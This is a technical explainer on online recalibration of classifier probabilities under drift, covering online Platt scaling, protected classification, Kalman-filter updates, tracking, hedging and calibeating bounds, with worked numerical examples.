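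An increasing map with a flat stretch could forecast 0.4 for the two lower groups and 0.7 for the highest. These forecasts would be calibrated but would no longer distinguish the groups with event rates of 60% and 20%. Recovering that distinction requires information beyond the order of the scores, and often retraining. Tasche shows that the correct new probability is a function of the old one only if the old score is still as informative about the label as the whole input, which is a strong assumption.

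### Online Platt scaling

Fitting a and b by minimising the log loss is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Here the sum has one feature, logit f, and a constant term. Gupta and Ramdas's online Platt scaling therefore uses an existing algorithm for online logistic regression, the online Newton step, which adjusts the size of each update to the data already seen.

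At step t, the gradient of the log loss with respect to a and b is

g_t = (p_t − y_t) · (logit f_t, 1).

The method adds the outer product of this gradient with itself to a two-by-two matrix A, and then updates the parameters:

A_t = A_{t−1} + g_t g_tᵀ

(a, b)_{t+1} = (a, b)_t − 10 · A_t⁻¹ g_t

In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments, A starts with 100 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the parameters start at (1, 0), which leaves the forecasts unchanged. If an update takes the parameters farther than 100 from the origin, the method moves them back within that distance.

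Suppose three images in a row get a score of 0.8, and they show a deer, another deer and a truck:

| Step | a | b | Forecast | Image shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | Deer |
| 2 | 0.891 | −0.079 | 0.761 | Deer |
| 3 | 0.789 | −0.152 | 0.720 | Truck |
| 4 | 0.827 | −0.125 | 0.735 | |

At step 1 the error is 0.8, so the gradient is 0.8 × (1.386, 1) = (1.109, 0.8). The matrix divides the gradient by about 102, and the result is multiplied by 10, so a falls by 0.109 and b by 0.079. The update after the truck's label moves the forecast back by less, because the error is only −0.28.

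The labels for the two deer also change forecasts at other scores. With the parameters from step 3, the forecast for an image scored at 0.2 rises from 0.2 to 0.223. The method changes both parameters because mistakes at a single score could come from either overconfidence or a bias towards vehicles. Separating the two causes requires labels at other scores.

### The regret bound

Gupta and Ramdas compare the method with the best fixed pair (a, b) in hindsight, among all pairs with a² + b² ≤ B². The regret R_T is the method's total log loss minus that pair's total log loss. Their theorem states that, for any sequence of inputs and labels,

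R_T ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) log T + 1,

provided that every f_t is between 0.01 and 0.99, B is at least 1 and T is at least 10. For B = 2 and T = 10,000 the bound is about 506, or 0.05 per step. That isn't small. In the earlier example of a system that forecast 0.9 for events with an 80% rate, miscalibration added only 0.022 to the average log loss. Over a million steps, however, the bound falls to less than 0.001 per step.

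A radius of 2 is enough for the drift from 50% to 20% vehicles, since the pair (1, −1.39) is 1.71 from the origin. It is slightly too small for the drift from 40% to 10%, since the pair (1, −1.79) is 2.05 from the origin.

The stated constant may be too low. The proof uses a curvature value that holds for inputs of length at most 1, but the inputs here, which consist of the log-odds and a constant term, can reach a length of 4.7. The theorem also does not explain the method's performance in the experiments, where the parameters could move as far as 100 from the origin and the factor e^B would be extremely large. Gupta and Ramdas give another bound, 22B log(BT), for an algorithm called AIOLI. This bound has no exponential factor and equals 436 for the same values, but they found AIOLI slower and less well calibrated in practice. A third algorithm has even lower regret, but its running time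 grows with the 24th power of T.

Low regret does not guarantee calibration under drift, because regret compares a method with one fixed map. In the earlier stream, where every forecast was 0.75 and the event rate fell from 90% to 60% halfway through, the best fixed map leaves the forecasts unchanged. A method that never updated would have zero regret, even though its forecasts would be off by 0.15 at every step. Gupta and Ramdas suggest algorithms that control regret over recent data as a possible improvement. They also add tracking or hedging after the Platt map. Methods such as that of Hu and colleagues provide calibration guarantees that don't depend on the map having the right shape.

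### Refitting on all the data or only on recent data

An alternative is to refit a and b from scratch at intervals. Gupta and Ramdas include a version that does this every few hundred steps, which they call windowed Platt scaling. Despite the name, each refit uses all past labels, and the "window" is only the time between refits. Refitting after every label would make the total computing time grow at least as fast as the square of T, and in the worst case the regret would grow in proportion to T.

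A rolling window, by contrast, discards old labels. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such windows as a common way to adapt to drift by emphasising recent data.

Suppose a classifier gives every image a score of 0.8 for "vehicle", and vehicles make up 80% of the first 5,000 images but only 50% afterwards. After 1,000 more labels, a correction refit on all the data changes the score to only 0.75, and it takes 5,000 new labels to reach 0.65, halfway to the new rate. A correction refit on the latest 500 labels gets halfway after 250 new labels and reaches 0.5 after 500, apart from sampling noise of about 0.02.

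Online Platt scaling falls between these two. Its matrix A keeps growing, so its steps shrink. One deer lowers the forecast by 0.039 at the start of the stream, but by only about 0.0015 after 5,000 labels. With Gupta and Ramdas's settings, applying the average update repeatedly brings the forecast halfway, to 0.65, after about 300 new labels and to about 0.53 after 1,000. It adapts much faster than a refit on all the data mainly because of the multiplier of 10. With a multiplier of 1, the two would adapt at about the same rate. The larger steps from the multiplier of 10 also make the forecast noisier while the data are stable.

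Online Platt scaling would lose its advantage over a rolling window on a longer stream. If the change came after 50,000 labels instead of 5,000, online Platt scaling would need roughly ten times as many new labels to adjust halfway to the change, while a 500-label window would still need 250.

Fast adaptation is not always desirable. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) treat over-updating clinical models as a risk in itself. They use Bayesian logistic regression, which keeps a probability distribution over the parameters, and look for performance guarantees.

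### The beta version

Platt scaling applies the same slope to high and low scores. Beta scaling allows two slopes:

p = sigmoid(a · log f + b · log(1 − f) + c)

Setting b = −a gives the Platt map, with c as its shift. The first term matters most near zero and the second near one, so the map can correct a network that is overconfident only when it predicts a vehicle. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, while 0.05 hardly changes. A Platt map that matches these two values would lower a score of 0.5 to 0.32, while the beta map lowers it to 0.41.

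Gupta and Ramdas update the three parameters with the same Newton step, except that the matrix starts with 25 on its diagonal instead of 100. Their appendix gives the parameters' starting values as (1, 1, 0), which under the printed formula would turn a score of 0.8 into 0.14. Starting from (1, −1, 0) would leave every score unchanged, so the values are worth checking before implementing the method.

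### Protected classification

One can also keep several fixed maps and change their weights instead of adjusting a single map. *Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) does this with nine Cox maps, which combine shifts of −1, 0 and 1 with slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2. The map with shift 0 and slope 1 leaves its input unchanged.

Part of the weight is passive and stays on the network's own forecast. It starts at π, which Vovk and colleagues set to 0.5. They divide the rest equally among three jumping rates J, of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and place it on the map that changes nothing. Each step has three stages:

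1. **Jump.** For each jumping rate, a fraction J of the active weight moves, spread evenly over the nine maps.
2. **Forecast.** The corrected probability p_t is the weighted average of the network's own forecast and the outputs of all the maps.
3. **Update.** When the label arrives, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that its forecast gave to that label. It then rescales the weights to add up to one.

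The jumps keep some weight on every map. Without them, a map that had performed badly for thousands of steps would have almost no weight left and would take a long time to recover when the data changed.

The deer, deer and truck from the earlier example show the arithmetic. To keep it short, use only three maps: one that changes nothing, one that shifts the log-odds by −1 and one that shifts them by +1. For a score of 0.8, they give 0.800, 0.595 and 0.916. Use a single jumping rate of 0.3, which is far higher than in practice but makes the changes visible:

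| Step | Passive | No change | Lower | Raise | Forecast | Image shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.796 | Deer |
| 2 | 0.489 | 0.325 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.783 | Deer |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.265 | 0.212 | 0.073 | 0.765 | Truck |
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.114 | 0.779 | |

The table shows the weights after the jump. Before step 1, the passive part and the map that changes nothing each have a weight of 0.5. The jump takes 30% of the active 0.5 and divides it equally among the three maps, adding 0.05 to each. The forecast is then 0.9 × 0.800 + 0.05 × 0.595 + 0.05 × 0.916 = 0.796.

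The first image shows a deer. The lowering map gave this class a probability of 0.405, the unchanged forecasts 0.2 and the raising map 0.084. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives 0.100, 0.080, 0.020 and 0.004. These products add up to 0.204, the probability the combined forecast gave to a deer. Dividing each product by this total and applying the next jump gives the second row. By the third step the lowering map has 21% of the weight, and its share then falls after the image of the truck.

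### The cost of protection

The combined forecast can never lose much to the network's own. Multiply together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to each label that occurred, and the negative logarithm of the product is its total log loss. The updating rule makes the product for the combined forecast equal to a weighted average of the products for its components, using their starting weights. This average is at least π times the network's own product. Taking negative logarithms gives

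total log loss of p ≤ total log loss of f + log(1/π).

With π = 0.5, the method can therefore add at most 0.69 to the total log loss, however long the stream is. Vovk and colleagues compare this to an insurance premium. They also give a betting interpretation, in which each map is a gambler betting against the network at odds set by the network's probabilities, and can expect to make money only if those probabilities are wrong.

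A second part of their theorem covers streams on which the best map changes. It compares the method with someone who knows in advance which of the nine maps to use at every step. With the settings above and T = 10,000, if this person switches map once, the method's extra log loss is at most 14.1. Each further switch adds about 11.4 to this bound. These numbers are much smaller than 506, but the comparison covers only nine maps, not every a and b in a disc.

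In the stream where the vehicle rate at a score of 0.8 falls to 50%, the closest maps give 0.42 and 0.60. The map that gives 0.42 lowers log loss by about 0.21 per label compared with the unchanged forecast. At the slowest jumping rate, this offsets the log-loss penalty for a switch after about 55 labels, far sooner than online Platt scaling gets halfway. But none of the nine maps gives exactly 0.5, and after many labels most of the weight will be on the map that gives 0.42. A finer grid would reduce this error but require more computation and slightly increase the penalty per switch.

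*Protected Probabilistic Classification Library* (Petej, 2025) provides the method as a Python package that uses the same maps and jumping rates by default. The package has a streaming mode that takes one example at a time. Vovk and colleagues also describe a version for sparse labels, which keeps the weights fixed between labelled cases.

Extreme scores are a problem for both online Platt scaling and protected classification. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, and no Cox map with a positive slope can change it. Vovk and colleagues limit forecasts to between 0.01 and 0.99, the same range that Gupta and Ramdas's theorem requires. The limit discards information when an overconfident network gives most of its images scores above 0.99, because all of those images then get the same corrected forecast even if their logits differ.

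Vovk and colleagues note that the maps can use the input as well as the score, so the stewards could include one map for photographs taken at dusk and another for daylight. These could assign different probabilities to images with the same score but different event rates, which a Platt map cannot do.

### A Kalman filter with a calibration parameter

Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, go beyond recalibration and update the weights of the classifier's final layer after each label in the stream. Their network turns each image into m numbers, called features, and the final layer computes a logit for each of K classes as a weighted sum of these features. One of the method's other parameters has exactly the role of a temperature.

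A Kalman filter tracks quantities that change over time by keeping a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Here the quantities are the final-layer weights. With M for the estimated weights, S for their uncertainty, v for the starting variance and I for the identity matrix, each step begins by allowing for drift:

M ← ρM

S ← ρ²S + (1 − ρ²)vI

The forgetting coefficient ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1 the filter makes no allowance for change, and with ρ = 0 it discards everything it has learned. When the label arrives, the filter changes M in proportion to the prediction error, with larger changes where S shows more uncertainty, and then reduces S. A gradient step also updates ρ to make the observed label more probable, so the rate of forgetting can rise when the data change. In an artificial series with seven abrupt changes, ρ dropped at each one.

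These formulas are exact only if the labels are continuous quantities with Gaussian noise. Titsias and colleagues therefore treat each label as a list of numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and fit the logits to those numbers. But they compute the forecast by putting the same logits through a softmax, which makes it far too cautious when there are many classes. With 100 classes and a perfect fit, the correct class has a logit of 1 and the other 99 have 0, so the softmax gives the correct class a probability of e/(e + 99), or 2.7%.

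The calibration parameter, written here as κ, multiplies all the logits before the softmax. It equals 1/τ in temperature scaling. With κ = 10, the probability in this example rises from 2.7% to 99.6%. The method updates κ by a gradient step on the log loss. Ignoring the uncertainty in the weights, which the method averages over by random sampling, the step is

κ ← κ + η · (logit of the true class − average logit under the forecast),

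where η is the learning rate. If the network gives most of its probability to the correct class, κ rises a little. If it confidently predicts the wrong class, κ falls by much more. Titsias and colleagues report that this parameter greatly improved the log loss, but they do not report calibration error.

Since κ cannot shift one class relative to another, the final-layer weights have to correct for label drift. Each label then has to improve both the classifier and its calibration. For classifiers that combine many simple models, Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning*, use each new batch of labels either to train the classifier or to fit the calibration map. Their method learns which is more useful from past gains in likelihood. Titsias and colleagues use every label for both, but their calibration step then has to track a changing classifier.

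### Memory, speed and tuning

The table compares the methods on the stream in which every score is 0.8 and the vehicle rate falls from 80% to 50% after 5,000 labels. The third column gives approximately how many new labels each method needs to move its forecast halfway to the new rate.

| Method | What it stores for two classes | Labels to get halfway | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on all data | Every past score and label | 5,000 | Time between refits |
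| Refit on latest 500 | 500 scores and labels | 250 | Window length |
| Online Platt scaling | 5 numbers | 300 | Starting matrix and step multiplier |
| Protected classification | 28 weights | 55 | Maps, jumping rates and π |
| Kalman filter classifier | Final-layer weights and an m-by-m matrix | Depends on the learned ρ | Learning rates, starting ρ and others |

The speed figures come from a single large, abrupt change. A smaller change would slow protected classification most, because each label would give less evidence for a different map. If the vehicle rate fell only from 80% to 75%, none of the nine maps would forecast better on average than the unchanged 0.8, because the closest alternative gives 0.67. Online Platt scaling would still move its forecast towards 0.75.

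Gupta and Ramdas chose one set of values for online Platt scaling after an initial investigation and used it for all their datasets. The settings for protected classification are also fixed in advance, and because it uses several jumping rates, the choice of any one matters less. The Kalman filter needs more tuning. Titsias and colleagues searched up to 400 combinations of settings, made up of five learning rates for the network and κ, four learning rates for ρ, five relative scales and four starting values of ρ. They selected the combination with the best cumulative log probability on the stream. An operator of a live system cannot choose settings in hindsight, and would have to run several versions side by side or tune them on an earlier stream.

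Memory is unlikely to matter for the two-class methods, but it can matter for the Kalman filter. With 2,048 features and 713 classes, the final-layer weights and the uncertainty matrix contain about 5.7 million numbers, and the filter updates them at every step. All classes share one uncertainty matrix. A separate matrix for each class would take 713 times as much memory as the shared one.

More flexible maps are harder to update. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing map, can correct shapes that Platt scaling misses, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it needs more data to avoid overfitting and is less straightforward to run online.

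### More than two classes

With K classes, label drift multiplies the probability of each class by the class's new frequency divided by its old one, and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. The multiclass Cox map raises each probability to the power β, multiplies it by a separate factor e^(α_k) for each class k and rescales the results. With β = 1 and α_k equal to the logarithm of the frequency ratio for class k, the map corrects for label drift exactly.

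This map has so many parameters that it is difficult to use with a fixed grid. For three classes, Vovk and colleagues combined three values of β with seven patterns of shifts to get 21 maps. The same scheme would need 3,069 maps for ten classes and about 4 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. In theory, the extra loss from a switch grows only with the logarithm of the number of maps, but the computing time grows in proportion to it. For a network with many classes, it is more practical to drop the shifts and keep only the three values of β. This amounts to choosing between three temperatures and cannot correct label drift.

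Gupta and Ramdas developed online Platt scaling for two classes. For more classes, they suggested applying it to the top class or to each class separately, or using online multiclass logistic regression to update either a temperature or a separate scale for each class. They did not test these versions. Correcting each class separately can produce probabilities that don't add up to one, and rescaling them can disturb the calibration that each correction achieved. Rare classes also provide too few positive labels to track drift unless it is very slow or very large. A class that makes up 0.1% of the stream provides only about ten positive labels in 10,000 steps.

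## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes

An online correction with low regret can still be miscalibrated, even without drift, because the best fixed map may be miscalibrated. Gupta and Ramdas point out that only methods that use some form of binning can be calibrated for every distribution. The theory of repeated games provides stronger guarantees, which limit the calibration error for every possible sequence of labels and therefore under every kind of drift.

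### An opponent who sees the forecast

In the proofs, an opponent chooses the labels. Suppose this opponent sees each forecast first and sets y_t = 1 exactly when p_t is at most 0.5. The observed frequency is then 1 for every forecast value of 0.5 or less and 0 for every higher value. The gap between forecast and observed frequency is therefore at least 0.5 at every value, so K1 is at least 0.5. The Brier score is at least 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

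A better network would not help, because the opponent only needs to compute p_t before choosing the label, which is possible for any deterministic method, including online Platt scaling and protected classification. Gupta and Ramdas trace the argument to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid. Wide bins would not help either, since an opponent who knows the bins can move the threshold from 0.5 to the edge of a bin.

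Gupta and Ramdas acknowledge that outcomes in practice are not adversarial. Vehicles, for example, do not enter a nature preserve in response to a classifier's output. Assuming an adversary is still useful because a bound that holds for the worst possible labels requires no assumption about how the data change. But such a bound also covers streams that no camera would ever record, so it can be far higher than the error an operator would see.

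### Randomising between neighbouring values

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration against the opponent by drawing each forecast at random. The opponent may know the probabilities of the draw but must choose the label without knowing which forecast was drawn. In 1999 Foster showed that drawing between two values is enough, and that the two can be arbitrarily close together.

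A small example shows why this works. For each forecast value, keep a surplus: the number of events that followed it minus the number expected. Suppose ten forecasts of 0.5 led to eight events, a surplus of +3, and ten forecasts of 0.6 led to four events, a surplus of −2. The squares of the two surpluses add up to 13, and the forecaster wants to keep this sum small. The table gives the sum after the next step:

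| Next forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 16.25 | 10.25 |
| 0.6 for certain | 11.56 | 15.76 |
| 0.5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0.6 | 13.44 on average | 13.56 on average |

If the forecaster chooses either forecast with certainty, the opponent can choose a label that makes the sum much larger. The forecaster instead draws between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of the surpluses, so that 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2 and both labels have almost the same small effect on the sum.

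A suitable pair of neighbours always exists. The surplus is never negative at a forecast of 0 and never positive at a forecast of 1, so its sign must change somewhere between them. If the surplus is exactly zero at some value, the forecaster can use that value.

Increasing the number of evenly spaced values, m, reduces the error from the spacing between them but increases the error from controlling m surpluses at once. Over T steps, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a total of order T/m for the first error and √(mT) for the second. The two are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which makes the total error of order T^(2/3) and the average error per step of order T^(−1/3). For a million steps, this means about 100 values and an average error of around 0.01, ignoring constants.

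On its own, this method produces calibrated forecasts that have no skill. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's algorithm on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting the average frequency of rain. A randomised method is useful only when combined with a forecaster that can distinguish between cases.

### Tracking

Tracking uses the network's probability only to sort cases into bins. It replaces the forecast by the share of events among earlier cases in the same bin, or by the middle of the bin if there are none. Suppose the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 receives the following five images:

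| Case in the bin | Network's forecast | Tracking's forecast | Image shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Truck |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | Deer |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | Truck |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Truck |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | Truck |

The sixth image in the bin will get a forecast of 0.80, whatever its exact score. The early forecasts are erratic, and the squared errors in the table add up to 1.49 for tracking and 0.90 for the network. The forecast of 1.00 for an image that turned out to be a deer would also make the log loss infinite, so a version for the log loss has to keep its forecasts away from 0 and 1.

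As cases accumulate, tracking's Brier score approaches that of a forecaster who knew each bin's final event rate from the start, which is the refinement of the binned forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022) coined the term "calibeating" for reaching this score, which means that the new forecaster beats the old one by the old one's calibration error.

The cost of not knowing the rates in advance follows from an identity. Let ȳ_n be the average of the first n labels in a bin that receives N cases in all. Then

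Σ_{n=1}^{N} (y_n − ȳ_N)² = Σ_{n=2}^{N} (1 − 1/n) · (y_n − ȳ_{n−1})².

The left side is the total squared error of the final average. Tracking's total is the right side without the factors (1 − 1/n), plus the error on the first case. The two totals therefore differ by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly log N + 1. With ten bins and 10,000 cases spread evenly among them, tracking's Brier score is at most 0.008 above the refinement.

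Even this small added error can exceed the improvement from tracking. In the earlier system, events occurred at rates of 0.8 and 0.3 after forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3. Its squared calibration error was 0.005, so tracking can lower its Brier score by at most that much. If tracking starts from the system's own forecasts, learning the two rates adds an average of about 0.011 to the Brier score over 200 cases. This average falls below 0.005 only after 500 to 600 cases.

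Chen and colleagues describe tracking as a special case of a general recipe that runs a separate low-regret method for each distinct value of the original forecast. For the Brier score and the log loss, they prove that the total extra loss is of order |Q| log T, where |Q| is the number of distinct values. They also prove that no method can do better than order |Q| log(T/|Q|) in the worst case, so tracking is close to optimal. Rounding therefore matters, because if every score is different, the refinement is zero and no online method can match it.

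Tracking has no guarantee of calibration, because it is deterministic. Suppose all the cases fall in one bin and the opponent again chooses an event exactly when the forecast is at most 0.5. The forecasts soon alternate between 0.5 and values just above it. An event follows every forecast of 0.5 and none of the higher ones, so K1 approaches 0.5. Yet the forecasts converge to 0.5 and half the labels are events, so a very small change to each forecast would make them calibrated.

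### Hedging within bins

Hedging replaces the average in each bin with a randomised forecast. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, were the first to define online recalibration as a problem with two requirements. The new forecasts must be calibrated for any sequence of labels, and their average loss must be almost as low as that of the original forecasts. Their algorithm divides the original forecasts into bins and runs a separate copy of a randomised calibration algorithm in each. At each step, only the copy for the bin containing the original forecast makes a new forecast and receives the label. Gupta and Ramdas, who use this idea under the name "calibeating", write that it can equally be credited to Kuleshov and Ermon.

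Recalibration preserves accuracy because the original forecasts within a bin are nearly the same, so replacing them with one constant would hardly change the loss. The copy of the calibrated forecaster that runs in that bin has a loss at most slightly higher than that of any constant. Each copy therefore does about as well as the original forecasts in its bin, and the recalibrated forecasts as a whole do about as well as the originals.

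The second step requires a proper loss. Kuleshov and Ermon give the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1 as a counterexample for the absolute error. A calibrated forecaster without other information would settle on 1/3, with an average error of 0.44, while always forecasting 0 gives an average of only 0.33. They prove that no algorithm can recalibrate to arbitrary accuracy under a loss that is not proper, even if the correction is fitted once on a batch.

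Gupta and Ramdas apply hedging to the output of online Platt scaling. With bins of width ε, they prove that for any sequence of labels

expected calibration error ≤ ε/2 + 2/√(ε²T).

The expectation is over the algorithm's random draws, not over the data. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 at T = 10,000 and 0.07 at T = 1,000,000. A bound of 0.25 is of little use, because a typical miscalibrated network has a much smaller calibration error. The best width is ε = 2/T^(1/4), which gives a bound of 2/T^(1/4), or 0.20 and 0.063 at the same two values of T. Halving this bound requires 16 times as many labels.

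The rate is slow because the method splits the data twice. With a width of 0.1, it has ten bins for the incoming forecasts and ten possible outputs in each bin, so it divides the labels among 100 separate surpluses. A randomised method that ignored the network would divide them among only ten.

The bound would be the same if random numbers replaced the Platt-scaled forecasts. Online Platt scaling contributes skill, and a second bound limits how much of it is lost. In expectation, hedging lowers sharpness by at most ε + (log T + 1)/(ε²T). With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.20 at 10,000 steps and 0.10 at a million. The corresponding limit for tracking is 0.11 at 10,000 steps, because tracking does not split the labels a second time.

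### Keeping the loss low

A bound on calibration error is much more useful if the forecasts also keep the network's skill. (ε, ε²)-recalibration requires the expected K1 to be at most ε and the expected average loss to be at most ε² higher than that of the original forecasts. With ε = 0.1, the expected calibration error can be up to 0.1 and the expected Brier score can rise by up to 0.01. The square suits the Brier score because moving a forecast by ε away from the true probability raises the expected score by ε².

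Researchers have greatly reduced the number of steps needed. The last column leaves out all constants:

| Work | Steps needed, by order of magnitude | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017 | ε⁻⁸ | 100,000,000 |
| Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026 | ε⁻³ | 1,000 |

The 2017 figure is high because Kuleshov and Ermon's analysis gives the same bound for calibration error and extra loss, of order ε + 1/(ε√T) after T steps with bins of width ε. Guaranteeing extra loss of order ε² therefore requires bins of width ε², and the second term then falls to ε² only after about ε⁻⁸ steps.

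Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, replaced the separate copies with a single algorithm that controls both calibration error and extra loss. Their introduction gives bounds of order ε + 1/√(εT) for calibration error and ε² + 1/√(εT) for extra loss. These imply ε⁻⁵ steps, or 100,000 in the table's last column, although Hu and colleagues credit the work with ε⁻⁴. Okoroafor and colleagues also show that the user can trade one error against the other. Both can be of order T^(−1/3), or the extra loss can fall to order T^(−2/5) if the calibration error rises to order T^(−1/5). For 100,000 steps, that means about 0.02 for both, or 0.01 for extra loss and 0.1 for calibration error.

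### An algorithm with two objectives

Hu and colleagues reached ε⁻³ in July 2026 and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm builds on Blackwell approachability, a 1956 method for repeated games in which each round produces several scores. The player tries to bring the average of every score into a target range, whatever the opponent does.

One of the two scores here is calibration error and the other is extra loss. For each value s on a fine grid of possible forecasts, the algorithm keeps a number u_s between −1 and 1. It is positive if s has tended to be too high and negative if s has tended to be too low. Two weights, α for calibration and β for loss, add up to one. Each step has four parts:

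1. The network's forecast f_t arrives.
2. The algorithm chooses two neighbouring grid values and a probability for each, so that α times the expected calibration penalty plus β times the expected extra loss is at most about αε + βε². The penalty for forecasting s is u_s · (s − y), and the limit must hold for both possible labels.
3. The algorithm draws p_t from the two values and issues it.
4. When y_t arrives, u_s for the issued value moves towards 1 if the forecast was too high and towards −1 if it was too low. Weight moves to whichever objective is further above its target.

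A geometric argument proves that part 2 is always possible. As in the example with surpluses, the main step is to find two neighbouring values with errors in opposite directions.

The improvement to ε⁻³ comes from treating the objectives unequally. Making weight adjustments of size η adds an error of order η to both objectives, plus a second error of order 1/(ηT) to any objective that does not start with all the weight. If both objectives had this second error, keeping it below ε² would take ε⁻⁴ steps. Hu and colleagues set η to about ε² and start with all the weight on extra loss, so only calibration has the second error. Keeping that error below calibration's looser target of ε takes about ε⁻³ steps.

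With ε = 0.1 and the Brier score, the constants in Hu and colleagues' proof raise the bound from 1,000 to about 230,000 steps. The simpler hedging bound falls to a calibration error of 0.1 after 160,000 steps, but it does not limit the extra loss to 0.01. Both figures cover the worst possible labels, so they do not predict how the methods perform on ordinary data.

The theorem applies to proper losses whose value changes by a limited amount when the forecast changes slightly. This includes the Brier score but not the log loss, which can become infinite when the forecast is 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues suggest replacing the log loss with a bounded approximation. They also prove a version of the theorem that holds with high probability instead of on average, and another for K2 that needs slightly more steps.

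### Why fewer steps are not enough

The lower bound uses a stream in which the network's forecasts equal the true probabilities of the labels. The forecasts cycle through values spaced ε apart between 0.25 and 0.75. The observed frequencies still differ from the forecasts by chance, and reducing these differences to about ε takes about ε⁻² labels for each value. There are about 1/(2ε) values, so the stream needs about ε⁻³ steps in total.

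A forecaster could reduce the noise by merging forecast values. Always forecasting 0.5, for example, would pool all the labels and soon be well calibrated, but it would raise the Brier score by about 0.02, more than the 0.01 allowed when ε = 0.1. The limit on extra loss lets a forecaster move its forecasts by only about ε on average, so it can merge only nearby values, and this reduces the noise by at most a constant factor.

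Hu and colleagues proved the main result about their algorithm before consulting any language models. They then prompted models with a related lower bound from earlier in 2026, and the models suggested the lower-bound argument and the extension to K2.

The lower bound does not apply to calibration alone, where merging is allowed. For that easier problem, the best known upper bound on total error was of order T^(2/3) for nearly 30 years. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved a bound of order T^(2/3−η) for some positive constant η. Their proof does not give a value for η, as *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) notes, and turning it into an efficient algorithm is not straightforward. The result matters more to theory than to recalibration, because Hu and colleagues' lower bound rules out the same improvement for a method that must also keep the extra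 loss below ε².

### Combining calibeating and calibration

Recalibration only keeps the loss from rising much, whereas calibeating requires it to fall to the original forecaster's refinement. If a badly miscalibrated network's forecasts are all off by 0.2, a recalibrated forecaster may keep almost the same Brier score, but a calibeating one must lower it by about 0.04.

Calibeating alone does not ensure calibration, as tracking shows, so researchers have looked for methods that achieve both. Chen and colleagues found one for two classes that keeps the optimal logarithmic rate for calibeating. Its average squared calibration error falls at roughly T^(−1/2). They asked whether this error could fall at T^(−2/3), the best rate known for a method that aims only at calibration.

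Hu and colleagues answered yes, up to logarithmic factors, by running two methods in sequence. Tracking first lowers the loss to about the network's refinement. The two-objective algorithm then calibrates tracking's output, adding at most ε² to the loss. The combination needs about ε⁻³ steps if the original forecasts take no more than about 1/ε distinct values. A network's scores must be rounded to a grid to meet this condition, and the guarantee then refers to the refinement of the rounded scores.

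The same approach works with several forecasters. Chen and colleagues run a separate tracker for each one and combine the results with weights that depend on past loss. With N forecasters, this adds only a term of order log N to the total loss. An operator who cannot decide between correction methods could therefore run all of them and do almost as well as the best method does once tracking has removed its calibration error.

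The choice of loss matters more for calibeating than for calibration. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that a method whose squared calibration error vanishes is also calibrated under every bounded proper loss. Calibeating under one loss does not guarantee calibeating under another. For example, they construct two perfectly calibrated sequences, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another standard bounded loss. Tracking is safe for losses that change smoothly with the forecast, but not for every bounded loss.

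A stronger property, complete calibeating, removes this dependence on the loss. It requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within every group of images that share both an old and a new forecast. Suppose a method issues 0.5 both for images that the network scored at 0.2, where the event rate is 40%, and for images that it scored at 0.8, where the rate is 60%. If the two groups are equally large, the forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, but the network's score still contains useful information. Complete calibeating rules this out, so the stewards at the preserve would gain nothing from also using the original score, whatever a trip costs them.

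### Recent periods and subgroups

All these bounds apply to averages over the whole stream, so errors in different periods can still cancel, as they did in the earlier stream with a constant forecast of 0.75. Errors that do not cancel can also stay large for a long time. For example, forecasts that are off by 0.35 for 200,000 steps in a row and perfect otherwise can have a K1 of 0.07 over a million steps.

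Tracking can be especially slow to adapt after a change because it never discards a label. Within a bin, it adapts no faster than a Platt map refitted on all the data. It can also undo some of the benefit of a faster correction such as online Platt scaling. If online Platt scaling lowers its forecast after the change, but the new forecast falls in a bin with many old labels, tracking will still return a value close to that bin's old event rate.

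One remedy is to restart the algorithm at fixed intervals, so that the guarantee holds separately for each block. Shorter blocks have weaker bounds, however. If an operator restarts hedging every 10,000 steps, the bound for each block is at best 0.20, compared with 0.063 for a million steps without a restart. The algorithms that Gupta and Ramdas suggest for controlling regret over recent data would not by themselves ensure calibration on that data.

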